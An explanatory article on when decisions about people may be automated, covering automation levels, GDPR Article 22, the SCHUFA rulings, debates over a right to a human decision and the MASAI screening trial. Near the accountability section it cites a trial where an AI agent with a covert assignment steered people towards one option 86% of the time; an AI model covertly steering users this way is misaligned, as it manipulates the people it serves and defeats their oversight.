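# Limits on Automated Decisions: Which Decisions Must Stay With People, and How Decision-Support Systems Are Kept Advisory

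## What counts as an automated decision

Organisations have used machines for decades to help decide whom to lend to, whom to interview, which benefit claims to pay and which travellers to question. Laws, professional rules and organisations' own policies limit this use. Some limits reserve a decision for a person however good the machine is, while others allow the machine to decide if a person will review the decision on request. The systems range from simple scoring programs to the AI agents of 2026, which can send a payment or close an account as well as recommend doing so.

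A fully automated decision is one that takes effect without a person having assessed the case. European and UK law describes such a decision as "based solely on automated processing". An advisory system, also called a decision-support system, informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. Neither definition depends on artificial intelligence. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection watchdog for EU institutions, counts programs that follow fixed rules as well as those that learn from data.

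### The steps of a decision

A decision about a person usually comes at the end of a chain of work, and a machine might do only part of it. The standard description of this process comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided it into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. When setting limits, it helps to split the third function into recommending and deciding, which gives five steps.

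When an employer fills a job, software can collect the applications and extract degrees and dates (gathering facts), score each applicant against the job description (analysing), propose a shortlist (recommending), select who gets an interview (deciding) and send the invitations and rejections (carrying out). An employer can automate any one of these steps without the others. One recruiter may read every CV and use software only to send the letters, while another may have software do everything up to and including the shortlist, then choose whom to interview from it.

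Each step can also be automated to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used a ten-level scale for this that Sheridan and William Verplank first drew up in 1978.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; a person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
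| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves |
| 6 | Allows a person a limited time to veto, then carries it out |
| 7 | Acts on its own, then always informs a person |
| 8 | Acts on its own and informs a person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts on its own and itself selects what to report |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without reference to any person |

For limits on automated decisions, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. A level 5 system waits for a person's approval, while a level 6 system acts unless someone stops it in time, so a decision goes through if the reviewer is busy or asleep. A decision that nobody looked at before the time ran out is fully automated, even though somebody could have stopped it. At level 5, a person can still approve a decision without reading it. The scale covers who has the power to act, but not whether that person assesses the case.

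Which step an organisation automates also changes the work left to people. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people ran a simulated control task with different steps automated, and the automation sometimes failed. While the automation worked, it helped performance most when it carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. The task was a fast-moving simulation, rather different from reading loan files, so the result applies only loosely to case decisions.

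### Applying a rule and judging a case

Many automatic outcomes are not automated decisions in the sense used here. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example in draft guidance on the UK version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A business decides in advance which payment cards it takes, and its system accepts or refuses cards accordingly. The guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), treats this as a decision by a person that the system merely applies.

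The guidance contrasts this with a lettings platform whose software analyses an applicant's letting history, ratings from earlier landlords, payment behaviour and "behavioural signals", then allows or prevents the lease of a high-value property. The outcome depends on an evaluation of the person as a higher or lower risk, and the ICO calls it a decision by the system. It is probably also a significant decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, because it affects access to housing. A video service's choice of what to recommend next is also automated, but it will rarely be significant.

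Older European law made the same distinction. In *Minding the machine*, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) compared two refusals by a bank. He wrote that when a cash machine pays out nothing because the account is empty, the refusal involves no judgement of the customer, whereas a refusal based on automated analysis of the customer's payment history does. Bygrave found "no obvious answer" for an intermediate case, a pension claim that a computer settles on income and assets alone, though he leaned towards treating it as an evaluation because even those two figures together make a rudimentary profile.

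The payment-card example does not extend to a bank whose managers fix a cut-off score and have the computer refuse everyone below it. People set the cut-off, but the score is still an evaluation of each applicant, and nobody has looked at any applicant's case. The ICO says explicitly that designing or building a system does not count as human involvement in its decisions, because that work happens long before any particular case arises.

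### When advice settles the outcome

Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office ran a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. Officials scrutinised applicants with higher risk ratings more closely. Two campaigning organisations challenged the tool in court, and the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office withdrew the tool before the hearing. An official took every final decision, yet applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were more likely to be refused, according to *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024), a study of automation in migration and asylum.

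An advisory system can settle an outcome in several ways, most plainly by filtering. If software removes an applicant before anyone opens the file, that applicant has had a fully automated decision, even if a person decides about everyone who is left. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, describe this as upstream automation foreclosing downstream outcomes, and point out that human input can be adequate in general but still miss a subset of people. Whether a system is advisory should therefore be judged separately for each group of cases that passes through it.

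Sorting leaves every case in the pile, but it works as a filter when readers stop partway down. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a CV sorter for academic hiring, defends sorting as the milder option because it removes no one. One post can draw well over a hundred applications, and committees usually read them alphabetically or by date, so strong candidates at the bottom get tired readers. Ordering by likely merit may well be better. But the audit also refers to CVs that a committee would otherwise skip, and if some CVs go unread, the basis of the order matters a great deal. That basis can be hard to check. On the audit's 300 synthetic CVs, sorting by length alone put every top candidate first, because the program that generated them had written longer documents for stronger applicants, so a good result on such a test is weak evidence that a sorter can rank by merit.

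The screening procedure can matter as much as the model that runs it. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) tested two procedures on 600 constructed pairs of CV and job. In one, a language model made a single judgement. In the other, an AI agent for the employer and another for the candidate exchanged evidence before deciding who should advance. The two-agent procedure raised the share advancing from 33.3% to 39.3% with GPT-5.5, and from 34.0% to 35.5% with Claude Opus 4.7. It also rejected some applications that the single judgement had let through, and no change of threshold on the single judgement reproduced its choices. An employer who changes only the procedure therefore changes which applicants a recruiter sees, though the experiment cannot show which procedure is fairer to real applicants.

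In a real process, the system's influence may go unnoticed because it is spread across several steps. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed vacancies through Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. An analyst turns the employer's wishes into filters and keywords, a commercial platform returns a ranked list of matching profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist from it, and the employer interviews and decides. People are involved at nearly every stage, but the platform's search excludes jobseekers whose profiles lack the right keyword, and no later stage checks for discriminatory results. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, recommends showing such filters explicitly, with their source and the policy for overriding them, rather than hiding them in a score.

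Sometimes a system's output triggers action towards a person before any final decision. A later Home Office tool, in use since 2019, rates couples who plan to marry as green or red for the risk of a sham marriage. Officials may then interview them, visit their home or delay the wedding for up to seventy days. Palmiotto calls this "automated suspicion" and objects to the official word, "triage", because it makes an investigation sound like allocating files.

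Regulators and courts partly recognise that a decision can be automated even when a person is involved later. The ICO's earlier guidance, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, treats shortlisting as a decision in its own right, so a later interview does not exempt the employer. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The EDPS goes further in its practical advice. People tend to follow a machine's suggestions too readily (automation bias), and where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it operated on its own. It does not call every support system an automated decision-maker, which seems right, because software that assigns a complicated file to a senior caseworker influences the case without deciding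 it. In harder cases, the question is whether anyone who could have changed the refusal assessed the individual's case before the refusal took effect.

### Involvement before, intervention after

People often confuse meaningful human involvement with human intervention, which happens later. Meaningful human involvement means that a person able and authorised to change the outcome assesses the case before the decision takes effect, so the decision is not fully automated. Human intervention means that a person reviews a fully automated decision after it has been made, usually at the request of whoever it affects, and may correct it.

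Two examples in the ICO's draft guidance show the difference between a decision with human involvement and a solely automated one. In the first, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the record and decides whether to issue a warning. The manager's role counts as human involvement. In the second, a bank's algorithm sets a customer's credit limit in real time, and no one looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats the bank's decision as solely automated, even if staff handle challenges well.

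Intervention therefore helps only those who ask for it, and the EDPS notes that people may not know a machine was involved. It also does not guarantee a different decision. Under the 1995 European rule, as Bygrave read it, an organisation had to critically review the criteria behind a decision after a successful objection, but did not have to change them.

A process can automate some outcomes and leave others to people. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who don't need a visa, the system issues an authorisation automatically if its checks find no match, and sends every other application to national officials. Similarly, Norway's immigration directorate fully automates approvals of family residence and citizenship applications, while caseworkers handle refusals. This means people are involved in the decisions where a mistake would hurt the applicant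 most, but it doesn't catch wrongful approvals.

### Three kinds of limit

A prohibited-automation rule allows a person to make a decision but forbids leaving it to a machine alone. For example, the International Labour Office's 1997 code on workers' personal data, which Bygrave cites, says employers should not base decisions about a worker solely on automated processing. A decision that a law or an organisation keeps for a person in this way, however capable the machine becomes, is a reserved decision. Other rules forbid a practice whoever carries it out, as when the same code says employers should not use polygraphs at all.

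Under automation with safeguards, the machine may decide alone if the organisation meets certain conditions, such as telling people, hearing their side or offering human intervention. The European Commission described one version in a 1992 commentary quoted by Bygrave. A bank could approve loans on a computer's score alone, but an applicant with a poor score needed protection, for example by holding back the answer until staff had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

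Confusing these limits leads to the wrong remedy. If a rule prohibits automating a decision, an organisation can fix a breach by having a competent reviewer assess each case. Human review does not make a banned practice lawful, so an employer barred from using polygraph tests cannot use one even if a manager reviews the result carefully. Where automation is allowed with safeguards, the organisation does not need a reviewer for every case, but it does need a working process for handling objections.

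### The French law of 1978 and the 1995 directive

Article 2 of the French data protection law of 6 January 1978, whose final text appears in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), covers decisions that involve an assessment of human conduct. No court decision of this kind may be based on an automated profile of someone's personality, while administrative and private decisions may not be based *solely* on one. On that wording, a judge may not base a ruling on the profile even after reviewing it, but a benefits office or a bank may use one if it also relies on something else. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The rule for courts has lasted, and a French government reply published by the Assemblée nationale called it, by then renumbered as Article 47,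 the main guarantee against wholly algorithmic justice.

Few countries followed at first. Bygrave found only Portugal, in 1991, and Spain, in 1992. The idea spread with the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. When drafting the directive, the Commission gave two reasons for the rule. The first was that people should be able to take part in decisions that matter to them, instead of having an institution judge them by the data it holds on them, their "data shadow". The second was that a computer's result looks so objective that an official may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

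Article 15 of the directive required member states to grant everyone a right not to be subject to certain decisions. The right applied only if four conditions were met: there was a decision, it had legal or otherwise significant effects, it rested solely on automated processing, and the processing was meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Exceptions covered contracts and decisions authorised by law, mostly on condition that safeguards were in place. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it fell if any one condition failed. He also noted that countries did not have to prohibit these decisions, as Belgium did. They could instead let people object, as Norway did, and allow decisions about anyone who didn't. He rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which hardly any decision would qualify because people write the programs.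 In his view, a decision was solely automated unless a person actively exercised real influence on the outcome, so it still qualified if an official signed the result without examining it. The EU has since replaced the directive with the GDPR, whose Article 22 keeps the word "solely", and the UK has rewritten its own version.

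## Choosing which decisions must stay with a person

The French law of 1978 sorted decisions by type and set stricter limits on automating court rulings than on automating the decisions of benefits offices and banks. An organisation setting its own limits also has to sort decisions, because a single rule would be too strict for some and too loose for others. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on what companies that build AI agents should disclose, finds it unclear which decisions those companies will keep for people however capable the agents become. Anthropic is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as its agents take on more AI research, but it has not named the decisions.

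### Listing the decisions and judging each one

The first step is to list every decision in the process, including those that staff think of as administration. An invented home insurer, for example, decides whether a claim form is complete, which team gets it, whether the policy covers the damage, how much to pay, whether to refer the customer to fraud investigators and whether to cancel the policy. Even checking the form can have the same effect as a refusal, because some customers will give up when the system sends their form back. Six criteria help to sort the list.

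| Criterion | Question | Points towards a person when |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly can a wrong outcome hurt someone? | It can cost them a home, an income, treatment or liberty |
| Reversibility | Can the organisation undo it, and how soon? | The correction would come too late |
| Discretion | Does the decision need a judgement of fairness, intent or worth? | The rules leave the answer open |
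| Detectability | Would anyone notice a wrong outcome? | Errors stay hidden |
| Time | How long can the decision wait? | Someone has time to read the case |
| Answerability | Who will explain and defend the outcome? | That person must have weighed the case to do so |

An organisation should first consider how severe a wrong outcome would be and whether it could be reversed. If the outcome would be grave and irreversible, a person should make the decision, even if automating it would save time or money. If an error would be small and quick to fix, the organisation can automate the decision and have staff check a sample. The insurer could automate payment of small, clear claims, but it should keep cancellations for a person because other insurers may ask the customer about a cancelled policy for years. The other four criteria matter mostly for decisions between these extremes.

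Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that better prediction cannot settle irreversible decisions that change the person who makes them. A model can estimate a student's chance of getting into a course or finding a job afterwards, but the student's values may change along the way, so the estimate does not settle whether the course is worth taking. Ji also criticizes work on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system and neglecting the person who has to live with the result. In such cases, the choice should perhaps stay with the student rather than an admissions officer or careers adviser.

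A lender finds out when a borrower it approved fails to repay, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it can't measure how often a machine refuses wrongly. Giving refusals to staff does not fix this, because the lender can't detect their wrongful refusals either. It needs a deliberate check, such as a second look at a sample of refusals, before it can judge whether staff or the machine decides better.

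When a decision is needed too quickly for a person to make it, the organisation can often limit what the machine decides. For example, nobody can assess a suspicious card payment in the fraction of a second before it goes through. The bank can let the machine hold the payment for an hour, but have a member of staff decide whether to close the account.

Signing a decision is not enough to make a person answerable for it. Nevada planned a tool to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the tool would analyse hearing transcripts and documents and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign if they agreed. A referee who disagreed would revise the text, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy, so disagreeing would bring extra work and scrutiny. The referee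 would be formally responsible for the ruling, but might struggle to explain it after spending only five minutes on it.

A formal argument also supports choosing decision by decision what to hand over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models the choice to hand a problem to an AI system that knows more than its user but has somewhat different aims. Handing over every kind of problem is rational only if the aims match almost perfectly, even when the system is an idealised reasoner whose workings are open to inspection. With a moderate mismatch, it can still be rational to hand over one type of problem if the system's greater accuracy or wider reach brings enough benefit. Real AI systems are less orderly than the model assumes, which if anything strengthens the case against handing over everything.

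### Is there a right to a human decision?

People who want to keep decisions with a person usually give some mix of four reasons: someone must answer for the outcome, being judged by a machine is degrading, people should have a chance to be heard, and no set of rules covers every case. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells a story that supports the last two. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. The check was wrong, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

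Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, discusses Taylor's case at length but rejects a general right of this kind. Huq asks whether a system makes fewer mistakes overall with a human reviewer than without one, since a reviewer will correct some errors and introduce others. The federal sentencing guidelines work like a simple formula, and in 2005 the US Supreme Court made them advisory instead of binding. Sentences for similar crimes then varied much more from judge to judge, and the variation almost doubled in some districts. Studies found that probation officers' overrides made a risk-scoring tool less accurate. Huq also cites Flint, Michigan, which gave in to pressure from residents and dropped a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes. People then chose where to dig and found far fewer bad pipes.

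On dignity, Huq points out that an overworked official who ranks a claimant in a few minutes can be more humiliating than a machine, and may also dislike the claimant. On the chance to be heard, he doubts that the people with good grounds are the ones who appeal, since money and education probably predict appeals better. He also argues that a hearing adds little where the law lists exactly which facts count, because new facts make no difference. If a tool leaves out something important, the remedy is to fix the tool for everyone. Huq suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

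The argument about accuracy is strong, although Huq accepts that wider variation between judges does not prove that they made more mistakes. The argument about hearings is weaker, because a rule with a closed list of facts still gives the wrong result when one of the facts is false, and a person in Taylor's position can point out the error. Repairing the tool helps later applicants, but Taylor may have lost the home by then.

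Several later writers accept much of this criticism. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, agrees with Huq and expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions, especially where a human decision means waiting years. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right has neither made decisions accurate nor protected dignity, and wants the law to support human agency by other means as well. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose one such means, an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside rules for whole systems. Such a right would have helped Taylor without requiring a person to decide every application.

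In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the comparison between human and automated decisions, arguing that the case for replacing flawed humans leaves out the emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. Shany (2023) finds that new human rights have won acceptance through broad political support as well as moral claims and analysis of a problem. A legislature may therefore reserve a decision for people because the public wants it to, even if the right to a human decision can't be derived from first principles.

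Huq makes exceptions to his conclusion, because he considers machines unsuitable when there is too little past data, when nobody can define what to predict (his example is tools that score teachers), or when the decision has an ethical component. His argument therefore defeats a blanket rule that people must decide, but an organisation could still sensibly keep many individual decisions for people.

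### Which reasons survive better machines

Human accuracy is a temporary reason to keep a decision with a person, and in parts of medicine it may not hold for much longer. In August 2026 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone could soon provide better care than doctors with AI. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists their evidence. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases. Twenty internal medicine doctors, tested on 302 of those cases, did so in 15.9%. A Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, although the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a randomised trial, patients with type 2 diabetes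 who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days with standard care.

The essay also questions whether human supervision always improves results. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that pairing people with AI improved results on tasks where people were better and worsened them where the AI was better. One cause is that experts often override advice they should have taken. Most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases, and doctors still matched or beat AI in a few recent studies. Two of the essay's four authors have money at stake, since Neal Khosla runs an AI health company and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Even so, a hospital that reserves a diagnosis for doctors only because doctors are more accurate should expect to revisit that rule fairly soon, task by task.

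Machines are already more consistent, faster and cheaper than people in many processes. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) notes that algorithms are often easier to correct, too, once someone has found a fault. But the same paper draws on administrative law for a reason to keep some decisions with people that holds even as machines improve. Government agencies are often more expert than the legislature and the courts, yet the law sharply limits their power so that they act in democratic and responsible ways. Being better at a task does not give anyone the authority to make the final decision. Even a perfect prediction of reoffending would not settle how much risk a society should accept in exchange for someone's freedom.

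The four reasons for a human decision do not all hold up equally well on this test. Unforeseen cases were a stronger reason in 2020, when Huq was writing about tools with a fixed set of inputs. A language model can read a letter about circumstances that no form covers, though someone with authority still has to decide whether to make an exception. Being heard also depends less on a human listener than it did, as long as the hearing can change the result. Dignity depends a good deal on how the people affected feel, and Huq suspects that their children will feel differently.

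Accountability is a lasting reason to keep decisions with people, but it applies to fewer decisions than people often assume. A company can answer for its software without anyone inspecting each case, as a carmaker answers for its brakes. Accountability requires a human decision-maker only when the person who answers for the decision must have weighed the case, as a judge must before passing sentence. Even then, the person with formal authority may have little real control over the decision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a trial in which people whose AI agent had a covert assignment to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time.

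### What people want to keep for themselves

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel to support in emotional distress. Each person rated one randomly chosen task per area, which gave 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

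Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Medicine and physical health averaged 1.95, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest average, at 1.51. In that last area, 31.8% wanted no AI involvement, about twice the overall share of 16.0%. People were divided on personal finance, where 18.7% wanted to hand over nothing and 17.0% wanted to hand over everything. Across all areas, people chose to hand over the whole task 15.0% of the time.

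Trust in the AI agent was most strongly linked to wanting automation. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with a desire for about half a point more automation. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. Worry about privacy varied between areas, but made no difference once the researchers accounted for other factors.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep the final say. One participant wanted help with scheduling but told the AI to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Support for this conclusion is modest, since 48.0% of the 2,156 written answers asked the AI to carry out the task but only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or a veto. Some people may have taken approval for granted, since the question did not mention it. The survey did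 not show the question to people who wanted no AI at all.

The participants also viewed AI more favourably than most people do (61.9% had a positive view), and they judged imagined tasks. Above all, the survey covers tasks people do for themselves. Someone may be willing to let an agent book their flight without agreeing that an airline's agent may refuse them one. An organisation that makes decisions about other people should ask them directly which of those decisions must stay with a person.

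### What a human review is worth

When the argument for keeping a decision with a person is mainly about errors, an organisation can work out whether reviewing every case is worth the money. Suppose the insurer's machine decides 10,000 claims and gets 400 of them (4%) wrong. Each uncaught error costs the insurer and the customer a total of 5,000. Reviewing a claim costs 20. Reviewers wrongly reverse 192 (2%) of the 9,600 correct results, and each wrong reversal costs 500.

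| | Reviewers catch 60% of errors | Reviewers catch 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 240 | 40 |
| Losses avoided | 1,200,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost of reviews | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Cost of wrong reversals | 96,000 | 96,000 |
| Net result | gain of 904,000 | loss of 96,000 |

The reviews cost 296,000 in all, including the cost of wrong reversals, and the errors would cost 2,000,000 if reviewers caught none. Review therefore breaks even when reviewers catch 14.8% of the errors. That is a low rate, but an insurer that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch can't know whether they reach it.

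Accuracy becomes a weaker reason for human review as the software improves, because reviewers must catch a larger share of its errors to break even. With an error rate of 1%, they would have to catch about 60% of the errors. Below roughly 0.6%, even reviewers who caught every error would introduce more errors than they corrected, unless they also reversed fewer correct results. If the insurer justifies review by accuracy alone, it should redo this calculation with every new version of the software.

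The sum treats 400 separate losses of 5,000 as equal to one loss of 2,000,000. It also ignores who bears the losses, so the result would be the same if every error affected customers in one postcode. It assumes a steady rate of errors, but a faulty update can get thousands of claims wrong in a day. It leaves out the extra days customers wait for a reviewer, and the benefit when engineers fix faults that reviewers report. It also leaves out anything owed to a person regardless of cost, such as a hearing. If the sum shows a loss, that is therefore a reason to improve the review or target it better, and only sometimes a reason to drop it.

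### Letting a machine approve but not refuse

One way to target human review better is a one-sided rule, which lets a machine approve applications but requires it to pass every possible refusal to a person. Norway uses such a rule for family residence applications. Some health-insurance laws also forbid automated refusals. Such rules are usually meant to protect applicants.

Such a rule also saves work. Suppose the insurer's machine would refuse 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, and half of its 400 errors are among them. Reviewing only those refusals costs 58,000, including wrong reversals, and breaks even if reviewers catch 5.8% of the 200 errors. If they catch 60%, the insurer gains 542,000, which is less than the 904,000 from reviewing every claim because the 200 wrongful approvals are not reviewed. If they catch only 10%, the insurer still gains 42,000, whereas full review would lose 96,000.

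Huq objects to reviewing only the decisions that go against someone. Reviewers will overturn some correct refusals, which may harm other people. A benefit paid to someone who doesn't qualify is not available to someone who does, and a mistaken release on bail can lead to a violent crime. If people have to appeal to get a review, those with more money or education may get more reviews. Sending every refusal to a reviewer automatically solves that problem, but reviewers will still overturn some correct refusals.

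Whether the rule reserves approvals or refusals for a person should therefore depend on which could do more harm. For a firearms licence or a pilot's medical certificate, approval is the dangerous outcome, so a person should make that decision. The insurer must also define a refusal carefully. A machine that is not allowed to refuse a claim could still offer 300 for damage worth 3,000, or keep asking for documents the customer does not have. The rule should treat both as refusals.

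### Letting a machine set the number of human readers

A machine can also decide how much human attention each case gets. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this on 105,934 women enrolled in south-west Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. It randomly assigned women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every screening examination, or to one in which an AI system first scored the examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, about a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

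Radiologists made every decision to clear a woman or call her back for tests, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues. They could see the AI's risk score from the start, but were told to read the images before switching on its marks around suspicious areas. They were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

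The machine thus decided only whether a second radiologist would look at the images. The criteria above suggest that this decision was sensible to automate. If the score was wrong, an experienced radiologist still saw the images, and later diagnoses would reveal cancers that the radiologist had missed. The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women, with a minimum of 3 cancers found per 1,000. The rate in the AI group was 6.1 per 1,000, so the trial continued.

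*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for all the women. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, with no significant increase in false alarms. They did 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other. In 342 cases the software failed to analyse the images, and those women got the standard procedure. Any organisation that delegates part of a decision needs a fallback like this and enough staff to run it.

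Finding more cancers at screening may do little good if most of the extra ones are harmless, so the trial's main measure was how many cancers doctors diagnosed between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* calls this a 12% reduction. But the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, within the 20% margin set in advance, but not whether it was better. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

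*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, counts breast screening among the tasks with the strongest evidence that AI assistance helps. The trial does not settle how much to delegate. No group of women had their images read by the AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the remaining radiologist improved or worsened the AI's results. It also changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images, and cannot separate their effects. A clinic that used the scoring without the marks would be using a procedure the trial did not test.

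## General laws on automated decisions about people

An organisation has to know which decisions the law already restricts before it lists the ones it will reserve for people. The EU prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, with exceptions, while the UK now permits most of them with safeguards. Other countries and states limit only their public authorities, or give people a right to opt out. Sector rules and the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is, can add stricter limits.

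### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, and refusing a loan or a job application usually has a similarly significant one. The 1995 directive required the processing to evaluate personal aspects, but Article 22 covers any automated processing, including such evaluation, which is called profiling.

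The EU's Court of Justice reads people's right "not to be subject to" such decisions as a prohibition, so an organisation can break the rule even if nobody objects.

The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because it must be freely given and few applicants would risk a job by refusing. The contract exception is the most disputed. An online lender may argue that it needs automation to offer instant loans at midnight, and a strict regulator may answer that staff could read the applications in the morning. The EU's data protection authorities accept in their guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software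 to sift out the irrelevant ones.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must supply the safeguards. Decisions based on special category data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin, need suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial public interest recognised in law. Separate articles require the organisation to tell people about the automated decision and give them meaningful information about the logic behind it.

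### The SCHUFA judgment

Lenders in Germany often buy credit scores from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. One lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. When the data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

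In case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The lender would have to explain it, but usually doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

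The judgment rests on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a poor score led lenders to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases, so it does not make every score an automated decision. Whether a score counts as one depends on how its buyers use it, which its maker may not know. The judgment also sets no threshold for how much reliance is too much. A company that sells scores would be wise to ask its customers how often their decisions depart from the scores.

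The court returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an understandable explanation of how the check had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

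### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data and privacy law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two changes. Article 22 would list the conditions under which automated decisions are permitted, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. An organisation could also use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A lender that automatically decides applications at midnight could therefore use the exception even if staff could read them in the morning, but it would still have to show that the decision was necessary for the contract.

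The Commission gave legal certainty as its reason. It added, in an explanation reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive. The EU's data protection authorities disagreed with the first change. In a joint opinion of 10 February 2026, they asked lawmakers to keep the prohibition in principle, but they too wanted a clearer rule on when a contract makes automation necessary.

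The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the amendment from its draft of 20 February. *EDRi's Assessment of the first draft*, by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion and urged lawmakers not to reopen Article 22. Lawmakers reopened it within months. The Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026) restores the right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its explanatory text keeps the Commission's point that a decision may be automated even if a person could make it. The May draft therefore keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use.

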